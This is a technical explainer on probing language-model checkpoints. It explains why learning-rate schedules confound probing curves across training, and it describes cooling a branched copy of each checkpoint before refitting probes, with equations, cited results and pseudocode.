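# Annealing a copy of each training checkpoint before probing it

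## Why checkpoints from one training run are not directly comparable

Annealing a checkpoint before probing it is a technique for studying how a neural network changes internally during training. It refines an older practice in which researchers take copies of a network from successive points in one training run and test each copy for some piece of information, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. This gives a curve over training time, but at each later point the network has seen more data and was usually being trained at a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each update changes the network.

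### Probes and selectivity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations. The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same from one text to the next. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on the activations of a frozen network (one whose weights no longer change) to predict a property of the input. To probe for grammatical tense, for example, the researcher feeds in thousands of sentences, records each verb's activations at one layer, trains the probe on some of the verbs and tests it on the rest. A property's decodability is how well a given kind of probe can predict it from the activations.

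The kind of probe matters because a more flexible one can extract more. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained two kinds on language models from several families. Their linear probe has a closed-form solution,

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y,$$

where each row of $X$ holds the activations for one word, $Y$ holds the correct labels, and $\lambda$ (0.01 in their experiments) keeps the entries of $W$ small. Their other probe was a little neural network with 64 hidden units. They used both to predict a word's lemma, the dictionary form that "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, such as plural or past tense.

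High accuracy can still mean very little, since a probe with enough weights may simply memorise which word goes with which label. Li and Subramani therefore used a control task, an idea they took from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They gave every distinct word form a random label, trained an identical probe on the random labels, and subtracted:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

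Subtracting a probe's accuracy on labels with no linguistic content can lower its score drastically. At the lowest layer of Llama-3-8B, the linear lemma probe was 86.4% accurate, but its selectivity was −0.003, meaning it did marginally better on the labels with no linguistic content. A quarter of the way up the same network, the inflection probe was 97.1% accurate, with a selectivity of 0.516.

### Checkpoints and learning-rate schedules

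A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network during training, with or without the optimizer's memory (the running averages of past updates that the training algorithm keeps). Training goes in steps. At step $t$ the optimizer computes, from a batch of text, a direction $u_t$ for changing the weights $\theta_t$, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the move:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t u_t.$$

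Engineers rarely keep $\eta_t$ fixed. Nearly all large runs begin with a warmup, in which the rate climbs in a straight line from zero to a peak $\eta_{\max}$ over $T_w$ steps. In a cosine schedule the rate then begins to fall at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual form, for a run of $T$ steps in all:

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_w}{T-T_w}\right)\right), \qquad T_w \le t \le T.$$

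The cosine falls from 1 to −1, so the learning rate decreases slowly at first, fastest halfway through, and slowly again before reaching $\eta_{\min}$ on the last step.

A warmup-stable-decay schedule postpones the fall. In the version that *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes, the rate stays at its peak for most of training and drops to zero in a final phase. If that phase starts at step $T_s$ and follows a straight line, then

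$$\eta_t = \begin{cases} \eta_{\max}\, t/T_w & t \le T_w \\ \eta_{\max} & T_w < t \le T_s \\ \eta_{\max}\,(T-t)/(T-T_s) & T_s < t \le T. \end{cases}$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists typical lengths of 1–5% of the training steps for the warmup and the last 10–20% for the decay, which is also called cooldown or annealing.

### Curves that turn downward

Information can become less decodable as a network trains. Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) reported an early example in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*. They trained an ALBERT, a small relative of the language model BERT, with 12 million weights for a million steps and fitted linear probes to its layers along the way. At layer 8, probes for parts of speech and for phrase structure improved very fast over the first 100,000 steps and then levelled off, with some fluctuation. The probe for semantic roles, which label who did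 what to whom in a sentence, peaked near step 150,000 and then declined slightly for the rest of the run. (The published curves average three neighbouring points, which removes a little of the fluctuation.) Chiang and colleagues suggested that some of the information in particular layers had dwindled while the network kept improving at its training task. They concluded from this and other tests that more pretraining does not necessarily give a model more comprehensive knowledge.

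Li and Subramani found that lemma accuracy tended to fall during training in two much larger models with public checkpoints, OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI and Pythia-6.9B from EleutherAI. They probed OLMo-2-7B between steps 5,000 and 734,000 of 928,000, and Pythia-6.9B between steps 1 and 111,000 of 143,000. In both models, lemma accuracy was highest at early checkpoints, while lemma selectivity gradually rose with further training, mostly in the middle and later layers. Inflection accuracy was high from the earliest checkpoints and hardly changed.

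Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random labels, so if accuracy falls while selectivity rises, accuracy on the random labels must have fallen even more. The exact word the network is reading is therefore harder to recover from the activations of later checkpoints. Li and Subramani interpret this as abstraction, with the model moving away from surface word identity as it trains. That is a reasonable account of what learning might do, but the learning rate was also falling throughout the run and may have contributed to the change.

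A third result concerns the overall shape of the activations and involves no probe. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the last layer's activations at the final token of many texts and computed their covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues $\sigma_i$ give the variance along each principal direction. With $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

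$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

which is roughly the number of directions that the activations really use. It equals 1 when all the variance lies along a single direction and reaches the full width of the layer when the variance is even.

Across OLMo and Pythia checkpoints, this number first collapsed, then expanded two- to threefold in what Li and colleagues call an entropy-seeking phase, and then contracted in a compression-seeking phase. Meanwhile, the training loss fell almost continuously. The OLMo-2-7B run showed signs of another expansion and contraction late in training. These changes matter for probing because a linear probe uses the directions over which the activations spread.

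Li and colleagues note that the first phase, the collapse, coincides with the learning rate's initial climb. They explain the later phases without reference to the schedule, using toy models simple enough to analyse mathematically. In these models, they relate the phases to the skewed frequencies of tokens and to a representation with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. This supports learning as the cause, but it doesn't show how much of the phases' timing and size in the large models comes from the schedule. Their checks with other layers, datasets and text lengths can't show this either, because they all use checkpoints with the same training history.

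### The learning rate at each checkpoint

For OLMo-2-7B anyone can work out the rate at a given step. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, give a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴, a warmup of 2,000 steps and a cosine that would reach 10% of the peak after 5 trillion tokens. They cut the schedule off after about 4 trillion. Each step took in 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or about 4.2 million tokens, which puts the planned end of the cosine near step 1,192,000. The formula above then gives these values:

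| Step | Tokens seen | Learning rate | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (first probed) | 21 billion | 3.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |
| 250,000 | 1.05 trillion | 2.72 × 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 500,000 | 2.10 trillion | 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 66% |
| 734,000 (last probed) | 3.08 trillion | 1.17 × 10⁻⁴ | 39% |
| 928,000 (end of the run) | 3.89 trillion | 0.62 × 10⁻⁴ | 21% |

The learning rate at the first checkpoint Li and Subramani probed was about two and a half times the rate at the last. Even the checkpoint at step 928,000 had not been annealed. Walsh and colleagues then trained the network in a second stage, lowering the learning rate linearly to zero on a different mixture of data. For the 7B model, they ran this stage three times and averaged the weights of the resulting models. Adding the released model to the end of a checkpoint curve therefore introduces new data and weight averaging along with the lower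 learning rate.

The learning-rate schedule for the ALBERT run is known less exactly. Chiang and colleagues list a learning rate of 6.22 × 10⁻⁴, 25,000 warmup steps and a million steps in total, but not the shape of the decay. If the rate decayed to zero, at step 150,000 it was still at 87% of its peak under a linear schedule, or 96% under a cosine schedule. In either case, nearly all of the decay came after that step, over the same period as the slow decline in the semantic-role score.

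A probe's score at step $t$ depends on the weights $\theta_t$, which depend on all the text and every learning rate up to that step. Within a single run, both histories are functions of $t$ alone. After warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the learning rate at every step, so each rate corresponds to exactly one step, and we could relabel the horizontal axis from "tokens seen" to "learning rate" without changing any score. Probing more checkpoints adds points to the same curve but cannot separate the effect of more text from the effect of a lower learning rate.

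The direction of the error is uncertain. Lowering the learning rate improves a network's text prediction, but on Li and Subramani's account, a network may improve at prediction while word identity becomes harder to decode. A falling rate could have the same effect, so a measured decline in decodability could come from the schedule. The size of the error is also uncertain. The ALBERT decline was slight, and small schedule effects would be enough to produce it or to hide a larger one.

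A warmup-stable-decay run is easier to interpret during its long stable stretch because the learning rate is constant, so a change in probe results cannot come from a change in the current rate. The final checkpoint is harder to compare with earlier ones because it has gone through a cooldown that they have not. Checkpoints from the stable stretch also still carry the noise that a high learning rate leaves in the weights.

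### Halfway through a long run and the end of a short one

Suppose someone wants to know what a network has learned after 1 trillion tokens, and probes the checkpoint at that point in a run planned for 2 trillion. If the learning rate follows a cosine schedule that ends at 10% of its peak, and we ignore warmup, the rate at that checkpoint is 55% of the peak. In a run planned for 1 trillion tokens, it would already have fallen to 10%.

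The two runs also have different learning rates before they reach one trillion tokens. After half a trillion tokens, the long run's rate is 87% of the peak and the short run's is 55%. Averaged over the first trillion, the rates are 84% and 55% of the peak. The weights have therefore followed different paths, and lowering the rate for one last step would not turn one network into the other. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) traces this difference to the schedule's formula. The planned length $T$ appears in the rate at every step, so extending a run changes which schedule would have suited it from the beginning.

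*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) credits Rae and colleagues (2021) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with the recommendation to end the cosine learning-rate schedule exactly when the training tokens run out. Under that rule, comparing training budgets requires a separate run for each budget, because an intermediate checkpoint from the longest run can't stand in for a shorter run.

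Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026) make the same point in *ZEMA*, which compares a new optimizer with the standard AdamW. They trained a network of 9.3 million weights on the TinyStories corpus for 3.2 billion tokens, evaluating it regularly. They warn that "intermediate checkpoints are mid-schedule", so the value at 0.4 billion tokens is not what a run ending there, with its learning rate fully annealed, would have produced. Warmup took up the first 10% of the run, so at 0.4 billion tokens the cosine decay had barely begun and the learning rate was still above 99% of its peak.

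Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and it normally improves more slowly as training goes on. In their AdamW runs with the smaller batch, however, it fell by 0.20 between 0.8 and 1.2 billion tokens and by 0.38 between 2.4 and 2.8 billion. A cosine learning-rate schedule that ends at zero would drop from about 18% to 5% of its peak over that later stretch. The faster improvement is more consistent with a gain from the falling rate than with a sudden improvement in learning, although a single schedule cannot prove this.

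Dadsetan and colleagues also point out that the two optimizers can still be compared fairly at the same checkpoint, because both followed the same schedule. The problem arises when comparing early and late checkpoints from one run, as a probing curve does.

One solution is to end each network's training with the same learning-rate decay. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a model with the architecture and initial weights of OLMo-2-1B, trained for 100,000 steps with multiple experiments inserted into its data. For the first 90,000 steps, the model followed OLMo-2-1B's cosine learning-rate schedule, which was still nearly flat because it was set for a much longer run. The learning rate then decayed to zero. For a fair comparison, the researchers continued training from OLMo-2-1B's own checkpoint at step 90,000 with the same decay, but without the inserted experiments.

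To make checkpoints from one run comparable, a researcher copies chosen checkpoints from the main run, called the trunk, which continues unchanged. Each copy, called a branch, then trains briefly while its learning rate falls to zero or near it, a phase called the cooldown. The researcher probes the final model from each branch instead of the original checkpoint. The results show how decodable a property would have been at each point if training had ended there with a cooldown.

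## What a falling learning rate does to the weights

Each training step estimates the direction of improvement from one batch of text, and another batch would have given a slightly different estimate. At a high learning rate, these sampling errors keep moving the weights around. As the rate falls, the errors move the weights less and the weights settle, which is the main reason for annealing a checkpoint before probing it.

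### The noise floor

A network with a single weight $x$ is enough to show the effect. Let its loss be $L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}dx^2$, where the curvature $d > 0$ sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of the minimum at $x = 0$. The true gradient is $dx$, but a batch gives only $dx + \xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is a random error with mean zero and variance $s^2$, independent from one step to the next. Gradient descent at a constant learning rate $\eta$ then gives

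$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta d)\,x_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum, provided that $0 < \eta d < 2$. The second knocks it away again. After many steps the two balance, and the variance of $x$ stops changing. Call this stationary variance $V$. Since $\xi_t$ is independent of $x_t$, the variances add:

$$V = (1-\eta d)^2 V + \eta^2 s^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{\eta s^2}{d\,(2-\eta d)}.$$

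The average loss above the minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}dV$, or

$$\text{excess loss} = \frac{\eta s^2}{2\,(2-\eta d)}.$$

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this calculation in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* to explain why training at a constant learning rate stops short of the best weights it could reach. They call the remaining error a noise floor, which more steps at the same rate do not lower.

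With $d = s^2 = 1$, the excess loss is $0.1/3.8$, about 0.026, at $\eta = 0.1$ and $0.01/3.98$, about 0.0025, at $\eta = 0.01$. A tenfold cut in the learning rate removes about nine tenths of the excess. The weight's typical distance from the minimum, $\sqrt{V}$, shrinks much less, from 0.23 to 0.07, because the loss depends on the square of the distance. A small shift in the weights changes the activations a probe reads roughly in proportion to the size of the shift. The features a probe uses may therefore change less during a cooldown than the drop in loss suggests.

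Cutting the learning rate to zero in one step would achieve nothing, because the weight would stay where the last noisy update left it. The weight needs some steps at a low rate so that its existing error can shrink while each update adds little new noise. The error also shrinks more slowly at a low rate, halving in about 7 steps at $\eta = 0.1$ but about 69 at $\eta = 0.01$. A cooldown therefore has to be a stretch of training, and its necessary length has to be found by experiment.

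Hu and colleagues solve one gradual schedule exactly. If $\eta_t = \eta/(2 + t\eta d)$, then after $t$ steps

$$x_t = \frac{2-\eta d}{2+(t-1)\eta d}\,x_0 \;-\; \frac{\eta}{2+(t-1)\eta d}\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\xi_k.$$

The noise from each step since the start of the decay has the same weight in the sum, so it largely cancels, as errors do in an average. Starting from the noise floor at $\eta = 0.1$ in the example above, 100 steps of this schedule reduce the expected excess loss from 0.026 to 0.0042, and 1,000 steps reduce it to 0.0005.

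### The river valley

A large network's loss curves far more sharply in some directions in weight space than in others. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the loss as a steep valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. The weights make lasting progress by moving along the river, while batch noise pushes them up the valley's sides.

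Their simplest example has two weights, one across the valley and one along it. A version with a very gentle slope shows what the learning rate does:

$$L(x,z) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 - 0.01\,z,$$

with noise of variance 1 in $x$ and none in $z$. Each step moves $z$ forward by $0.01\eta$, so the valley floor under the weights drops by $0.0001\eta$. The bouncing in $x$ adds the excess loss from the one-weight calculation. If $z$ starts at zero and $x$ is already bouncing at its noise floor, the expected loss is:

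| Learning rate | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.010 + 0.026 = 0.016 | −0.100 + 0.026 = −0.074 |
| 0.01 | −0.001 + 0.0025 = 0.0015 | −0.010 + 0.0025 = −0.0075 |

After 1,000 steps, the run with the high rate has the higher loss, although it has gone ten times as far along the valley. If we decay its rate for 100 steps with the schedule above, the bouncing mostly disappears and its loss drops to about −0.006, well below the slow run's. This reproduces the loss curve of warmup-stable-decay training, which falls slowly for most of training and sharply at the end.

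Wen and colleagues define the river as a curve along which the gradient always points in the direction of least curvature. They assume a clear gap between that low curvature and the curvature in every other direction, which is at least some $\gamma$, and they assume that the river turns slowly, with a small number $\kappa$ (below 0.01) limiting how fast. With $\Delta$ as the largest gradient nearby and $n$ as the number of weights, they prove four theorems:

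| Training process | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow (infinitely small steps, no noise) | Starts in the valley, possibly up one side | The weights come within $2\kappa\Delta/\gamma$ of the river and then follow it at nearly the pace of a point confined to it |
| Gradient descent (finite steps, no noise) | Starts on the river; $\eta$ below a limit set by the curvatures | The weights stay within $10\kappa\Delta/\gamma$ of the river; progress after $k$ steps is close to $\eta k$ |
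| Gradient descent with noise, constant rate | Straight river; normally distributed noise across it and none along it; small $\eta$; curvature that changes little | Expected loss is the loss on the river after progress of about $\eta k$, plus $(n-1)\eta s^2/2$ and small errors |
| Gradient descent with noise, decaying rate | As for the constant rate, with the gradual schedule above (with $\gamma$ for $d$) over at most 10% more steps | The part due to bouncing is at most $(n-1)\eta_k s^2/2$ plus small errors, so this bound falls with the current rate $\eta_k$; progress continues with the sum of the rates |

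(For small $\eta$, the one-weight calculation gives $\eta s^2/4$ per steep direction, half the constant in the constant-rate theorem. In both, the excess is proportional to the learning rate.)

Progress along the river depends on the sum of the learning rates. A cooldown that falls to zero in a straight line averages half the trunk's learning rate, so on this account the branch travels half as far as the trunk on the same number of tokens. A cooled checkpoint is therefore a settled network slightly further along the river than where its cooldown began, but not as far along as the trunk checkpoint that has processed the same amount of text.

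The theorems that include noise assume a straight river, no noise along it, and plain gradient descent. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the results extend to curved rivers. Large language models train with AdamW, which rescales each weight's update and carries momentum from earlier steps. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) concludes that, on a very flat and slowly turning river, momentum does little to speed up the weights directly and helps mainly by permitting a higher learning rate.

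The curvature also changes during training. According to *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), language models first move from sharper to flatter regions of the loss. A calculation that holds $d$ constant can therefore describe only a short part of a run.

### Predictable and unpredictable text

Wen and colleagues also suggest that the valley comes from differences in how predictable the next word is. In their account, nearly certain words, such as the last word of a well-known fact, produce the flat direction, while uncertain ones, such as the word after "I am", produce the steep sides.

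They test this on an artificial language in which each city has its own distribution of residents' names. A simple model with one adjustable score for every pair of city and name has, at its best setting, a total curvature for city $i$ of

$$U_i = 1 - \sum_j P_{i,j}^2,$$

where $P_{i,j}$ is the share of residents of city $i$ with name $j$. With ten equally common names, $U_i$ is 0.9. If 95% of residents share one name and the other nine names split the rest evenly, it is about 0.1. The loss is much flatter for the predictable city.

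They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, on sentences about the cities, once at a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The decay improved predictions more for cities with more varied names, although the rank correlation was moderate (0.388). Overall loss was lower after the decay, but the average loss on the predictable cities was slightly higher than in the constant-rate run.

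This suggests that annealing may not help probes for every property equally. If predictable facts depend on progress along the river, a probe for them might gain little from a cooldown, or even do slightly worse than one on the trunk at the same token count. That is an extrapolation from prediction loss in a small artificial task, and the experiment involved no probe.

### Evidence for the valley

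The simplest check mixes the weights of two saved networks. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are their weights, one measures the loss of the network with weights

$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B$$

as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. Two checkpoints that sit on opposite sides of a valley should have lower loss between them. From a checkpoint on the side to one near the river, the loss should simply fall.

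*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that the loss drops smoothly, with no barrier, along the straight line from the weights before a cooldown to those after it. The two networks lie in one connected region of low loss, so a cooldown does not appear to move the weights to an unrelated solution. This is reassuring for a method that uses the cooled copy as a stand-in for its checkpoint.

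To compare the two patterns directly, Wen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 with 124 million weights at a constant learning rate for 25 billion tokens. They then started a second run from the checkpoint at 20 billion tokens and decayed the rate over 5 billion. The loss formed a valley between the constant-rate checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, but fell steadily between the start and end of the decay.

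Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, plotted the loss of a language model with 210 million weights over a plane instead of a line. One axis ran from the checkpoint before the cooldown to the final model, and the other followed ten optimizer steps from the point under study. Early in the cooldown, the plot shows a valley running towards the final model. The valley is fainter halfway through, and by the end only a basin remains. They also found that the optimizer's short-term movement was almost at right angles to the overall direction of travel, as expected if the weights spend most of each step bouncing between the valley's sides.

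These plots show a two-dimensional slice through a space with 210 million dimensions, and choosing the first axis requires knowing where the cooldown ended. They support the picture but don't show that the whole loss has this shape.

*AMUSE* (2026) describes an experiment by Song and colleagues (2025), who restricted each update to the few sharpest directions and found that the training loss did not fall. When they restricted updates to the many flatter directions instead, it still fell. This fits the idea that useful progress happens along the valley floor, and it is stronger evidence than a picture because the experiment changed the training itself.

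Averaging the weights is another way to check whether they bounce around a valley floor. If they do, the average of several recent positions should lie closer to the floor than any one of them. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, averaging over windows of up to 2,500 steps greatly improved a model with 210 million weights trained at a constant learning rate, but a cooldown still did better.

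One reason for such a gap, according to Hu and colleagues, is that averaging finds the centre of the bouncing, which is not the minimum if the loss rises faster on one side than on the other. Decay also leaves some noise. They decayed the learning rate to a hundredth of its value on five branches of an image generator with 675 million weights, and averaging improved the images from all five.

Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, repeated the interpolation test on a language model with 160 million weights and an image classifier with 334,000. In both, the loss formed a valley between late constant-rate checkpoints and fell steadily across the cooldown. The image classifier predicts no words, so differences between predictable and open words cannot be the only cause of this shape.

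They also measured sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss, and found that it tended to rise during the cooldown in both networks. They attribute this to the smaller steps, which let the weights follow narrow directions that larger steps would overshoot. On this reading, a cooldown both reduces fluctuations in the weights and lets the network improve in directions where it previously could not. Some of what a probe finds in a cooled copy might come from that improvement.

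The main rival account does not rely on a valley. Schaipp and colleagues (2025) noticed that the loss curves of language models closely resemble a bound from convex optimization, the theory of bowl-shaped losses. This is surprising because neural network losses are not convex. Belloni and colleagues therefore tested a condition weaker than convexity, that following the negative gradient from any point on the training path moves the weights closer to their final values. The condition held almost everywhere in both networks.

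The rival account weakens the argument from the loss curve alone, because a sudden drop in loss at the end of training can be explained without a river. It does less to explain the interpolation and restricted-update results. *Through the River* (2025) notes that several groups with different aims have arrived at much the same geometry, under names such as "ravine" and "ill-conditioned valley". This geometry seems a sound guide to how a cooldown affects the loss, but nobody in this work used it to predict a probe's score.

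### From the weights to the probe

What follows in the next few paragraphs is reasoning from the noise-floor model, and experiments bear on only part of it.

Suppose a checkpoint's weights are $\theta^* + \delta$, where $\theta^*$ is the nearest settled position and $\delta$ is the displacement left by recent knocks. For an input $u$, the activations at some layer are approximately

$$h(u;\theta^*+\delta) \approx h(u;\theta^*) + J(u)\,\delta,$$

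where the matrix $J(u)$ gives the sensitivity of the activations to each weight. The displacement was random while training was under way, but saving the checkpoint fixed it. Feed the same sentence through twice and the activations come out the same both times. The error therefore distorts the features systematically, and is unlike the static on a bad microphone, which changes with every recording. Probing with more sentences will not average it away. Another checkpoint from the same constant-rate stretch would have a different $\delta$ and so a different distortion.

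What this does to a probe depends on the form of the distortion. In the most harmless case, every activation vector $h$ becomes

$$h' = Ah + b,$$

with $A$ an invertible matrix and $b$ a constant shift. If a linear probe $w^\top h + c$ worked before, then

$$w' = (A^{-1})^\top w, \qquad c' = c - w'^\top b$$

gives exactly the same predictions from $h'$. A researcher who trains a new probe on the distorted activations can recover these values, and the property remains as decodable as before.

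A probe carried over from another checkpoint keeps its old $w$, so it cannot adjust to changes in the activations. For example, activations might have only two coordinates and be spread evenly in all directions, with the sign of the first coordinate giving a verb's tense. If they rotate by 30 degrees, the old probe gets one verb in six wrong, while a newly trained one still gets every verb right.

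The model's output layer, which turns the last activations into scores for the next token, is linear like a probe, but nobody refits it when measuring the loss. Training can adjust it only through the same noisy steps that disturb the rest of the model. A cooldown can therefore improve the loss considerably by aligning the output layer with the features, while a freshly trained probe recovers about as much information as before.

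Refitting can't absorb every change. If $A$ shrinks one direction tenfold, the new probe needs weights ten times as large along it, and the penalty $\lambda$ in Li and Subramani's probe discourages large weights. The right direction may also be harder to find with few training examples. If $A$ flattens a direction completely, the information along it is lost. $J(u)\delta$ also need not be a linear function of the original activations. Its nonlinear part varies from sentence to sentence in ways a linear probe can't undo, and it affects the probe much like ordinary noise. We should therefore expect a cooldown to change a refitted probe's score less than it changes the loss or the score of a carried-over probe, but we have no reason to expect zero change. Dremov and colleagues found that newly trained linear readouts predicted the next token better as a cooldown went on, though the network was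 also processing more text.

The closest experimental support comes from *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), which studies tools that read a network's activations. Readers fitted to one version of a small network fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. Dingeto then fitted a map of the form $Ah+b$ between the two versions' activations, using about 7,000 pairs and no labels, and this restored the old readers' original performance. The same repair worked in all nine attempts between networks trained from different random starts. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the features had been stretched as well as turned.

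This matches the argument closely, since the old reader failed after the change but a linear map was enough to recover the information. Dingeto credits Duan (2026) with the same finding on models of 2 and 7 billion weights. Neither result isolates the effect of the learning rate. The networks kept learning during those 1,500 steps, which may explain more of the drift than bouncing does.

Probes sometimes keep working after the model they were fitted to is trained further. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that forecast how well a partly trained model will do on benchmark questions. A probe fitted to Apertus-8B, an open language model, at step 400,000 still scored 0.74 on the checkpoint at step 2,627,000. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. *Linear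 Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) finds that probes for harmful prompts can still work after distillation, an even heavier intervention that trains a model on another model's outputs.

Probing results also depend on the position in the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes between base models and their post-trained versions, which were trained further after the main run. The probes transferred well at the words of the text being judged, but only partly at the final position, where the model forms its answer. New probes could still decode the information there, although in four of six model families they worked less well on at least one set of texts after post-training.

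A broad two-way distinction, such as harmful versus harmless, may separate the classes widely enough that an old probe still works after the features rotate somewhat, whereas Dingeto's readers had to pick out particular names and objects. This would reconcile the results, but none of these studies tested it. Nobody can tell beforehand which properties an old probe will still detect, so a researcher who uses one probe across a whole series of checkpoints may mistake movement of the features for a loss of information. Training a new probe at every checkpoint, whether raw or annealed, removes most of that risk.

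## How to branch, cool and probe a checkpoint

Probing a cooled copy makes sense only if the copy resembles a network whose training ended at that point. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* tested this resemblance for prediction loss. For each model size, from 33 to 360 million weights, the researchers trained three networks from scratch on cosine schedules that ended after 10, 20 and 30 tokens per weight. They also trained one network per size at a constant learning rate and cooled copies of it to end at the same three token counts. The cooled copies' losses almost exactly matched those of the cosine runs. The researchers did not compare probe scores, which may match less closely.

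*Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) describes the same arrangement in astronomy, with one long training run of a network that emulates the light spectra of stars, frequent checkpoints, and several shorter decay runs launched in parallel from those checkpoints.

### The steps

1. During the trunk run, save each checkpoint with its weights, the optimizer's running averages and step count, its position in the training data, and the state of the random-number generator.
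2. Fix the cooldown's settings once for all branches: its length and shape (which the next section discusses), batch size, weight decay and source of text.
3. Copy a checkpoint and leave the original files alone.
4. Train the copy while its learning rate falls from the trunk's current value to zero.
5. Freeze the raw checkpoint and the cooled copy, run the same sentences through both, and record the activations at the same layers.
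6. Fit a new probe to each network at each layer, with the same kind of probe, training examples, search over settings and test examples.
7. If the trunk has a checkpoint at the token count where the branch ended, probe that as well.

In pseudocode, with a straight-line cooldown of $K$ steps:

```
for t in chosen_steps:
    raw    = load_checkpoint(t)        # weights, optimizer, data position, random state
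    branch = deep_copy(raw)

    for k in 0 .. K-1:
        rate  = raw.rate * (1 - k/K)   # nearly zero at the last step
        batch = trunk_data[t + k]      # or common_data[k]
        branch.update(batch, rate)

    for network in [raw, branch, load_checkpoint(t + K)]:
        for layer in layers:
            X     = activations(network, layer, probe_sentences)
            probe = fit(X.train, labels.train, settings_search)
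            save_score(t, network, layer, probe, X.test, labels.test)
```

The data position lets the branch pick up the text exactly where the trunk did. The random state matters if the network uses dropout, which switches off random units during training, or if the data loader shuffles as it goes. A quick way to test whether the copy is complete is to run it for a few dozen steps at the trunk's learning rate, on the trunk's batches. Its losses should match the trunk's, apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, something is missing from the saved state.

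A cooldown may change the size of the activations, so the same probe settings can act differently on the two networks. If it multiplies all the activations by $c$, Li and Subramani's linear probe with penalty $\lambda$ makes the same predictions as it would on the original activations with penalty $\lambda/c^2$. Halving the activations therefore quadruples the effective penalty, which may lower the probe's score even though no information has been lost. To prevent this, a researcher can rescale every activation coordinate to the same variance, or choose each network's penalty separately from one fixed list, using validation sentences kept out of the final test.

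Probes trained in small steps raise a similar problem. Dremov and colleagues trained linear readouts of next-token predictions every 1,000 steps during a cooldown, each for 2,000 steps. They started each readout from the model's output layer at that point in the cooldown. This is a sensible way to save compute, but a better output layer could give its readout a head start. A common starting point or a closed-form probe is safer for comparing raw and cooled networks.

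### Restoring the optimizer

AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2.$$

It then updates the weight by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon} + \omega\,\theta\right),$$

where the hats mark a correction for averages that began at zero, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\omega$ is the weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero.

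If the researcher copies only the weights, both averages start again from zero. On the first step the correction makes $\hat m$ equal to $g$ and $\hat v$ equal to $g^2$, so the gradient term moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. Normally the averaging cancels much of the batch noise. If the gradients are nearly all noise, the typical step is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}}$$

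of that size, or 0.23 for the common value $\beta_1 = 0.9$. The first step after a reset is then about four times too large, and it comes when the branch's learning rate is at its highest.

The disturbance should be brief. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the weight of old gradients in the average of squares falls by half in about 14 steps and by 99% in about 90, while a cooldown usually lasts thousands. Consistent with this, Dremov and colleagues got a slightly higher final loss when they reset the optimizer's state instead of restoring it as they normally did. They used a cooldown in which the learning rate falls as $1-\sqrt{x}$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1.

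Switching off weight decay also made that cooldown slightly worse. With some other cooldown shapes, including $1-x^2$, which keeps the learning rate high until late, switching it off could lower the loss. Dremov and colleagues attribute this to an extra reduction in the effective learning rate, because without the pull towards zero the weights stay larger and an update of a given size changes them proportionally less. Both tests measured only loss, so they suggest that a checkpoint may still be usable without its optimizer state, but they can't show that a probe's score would be equally unaffected.

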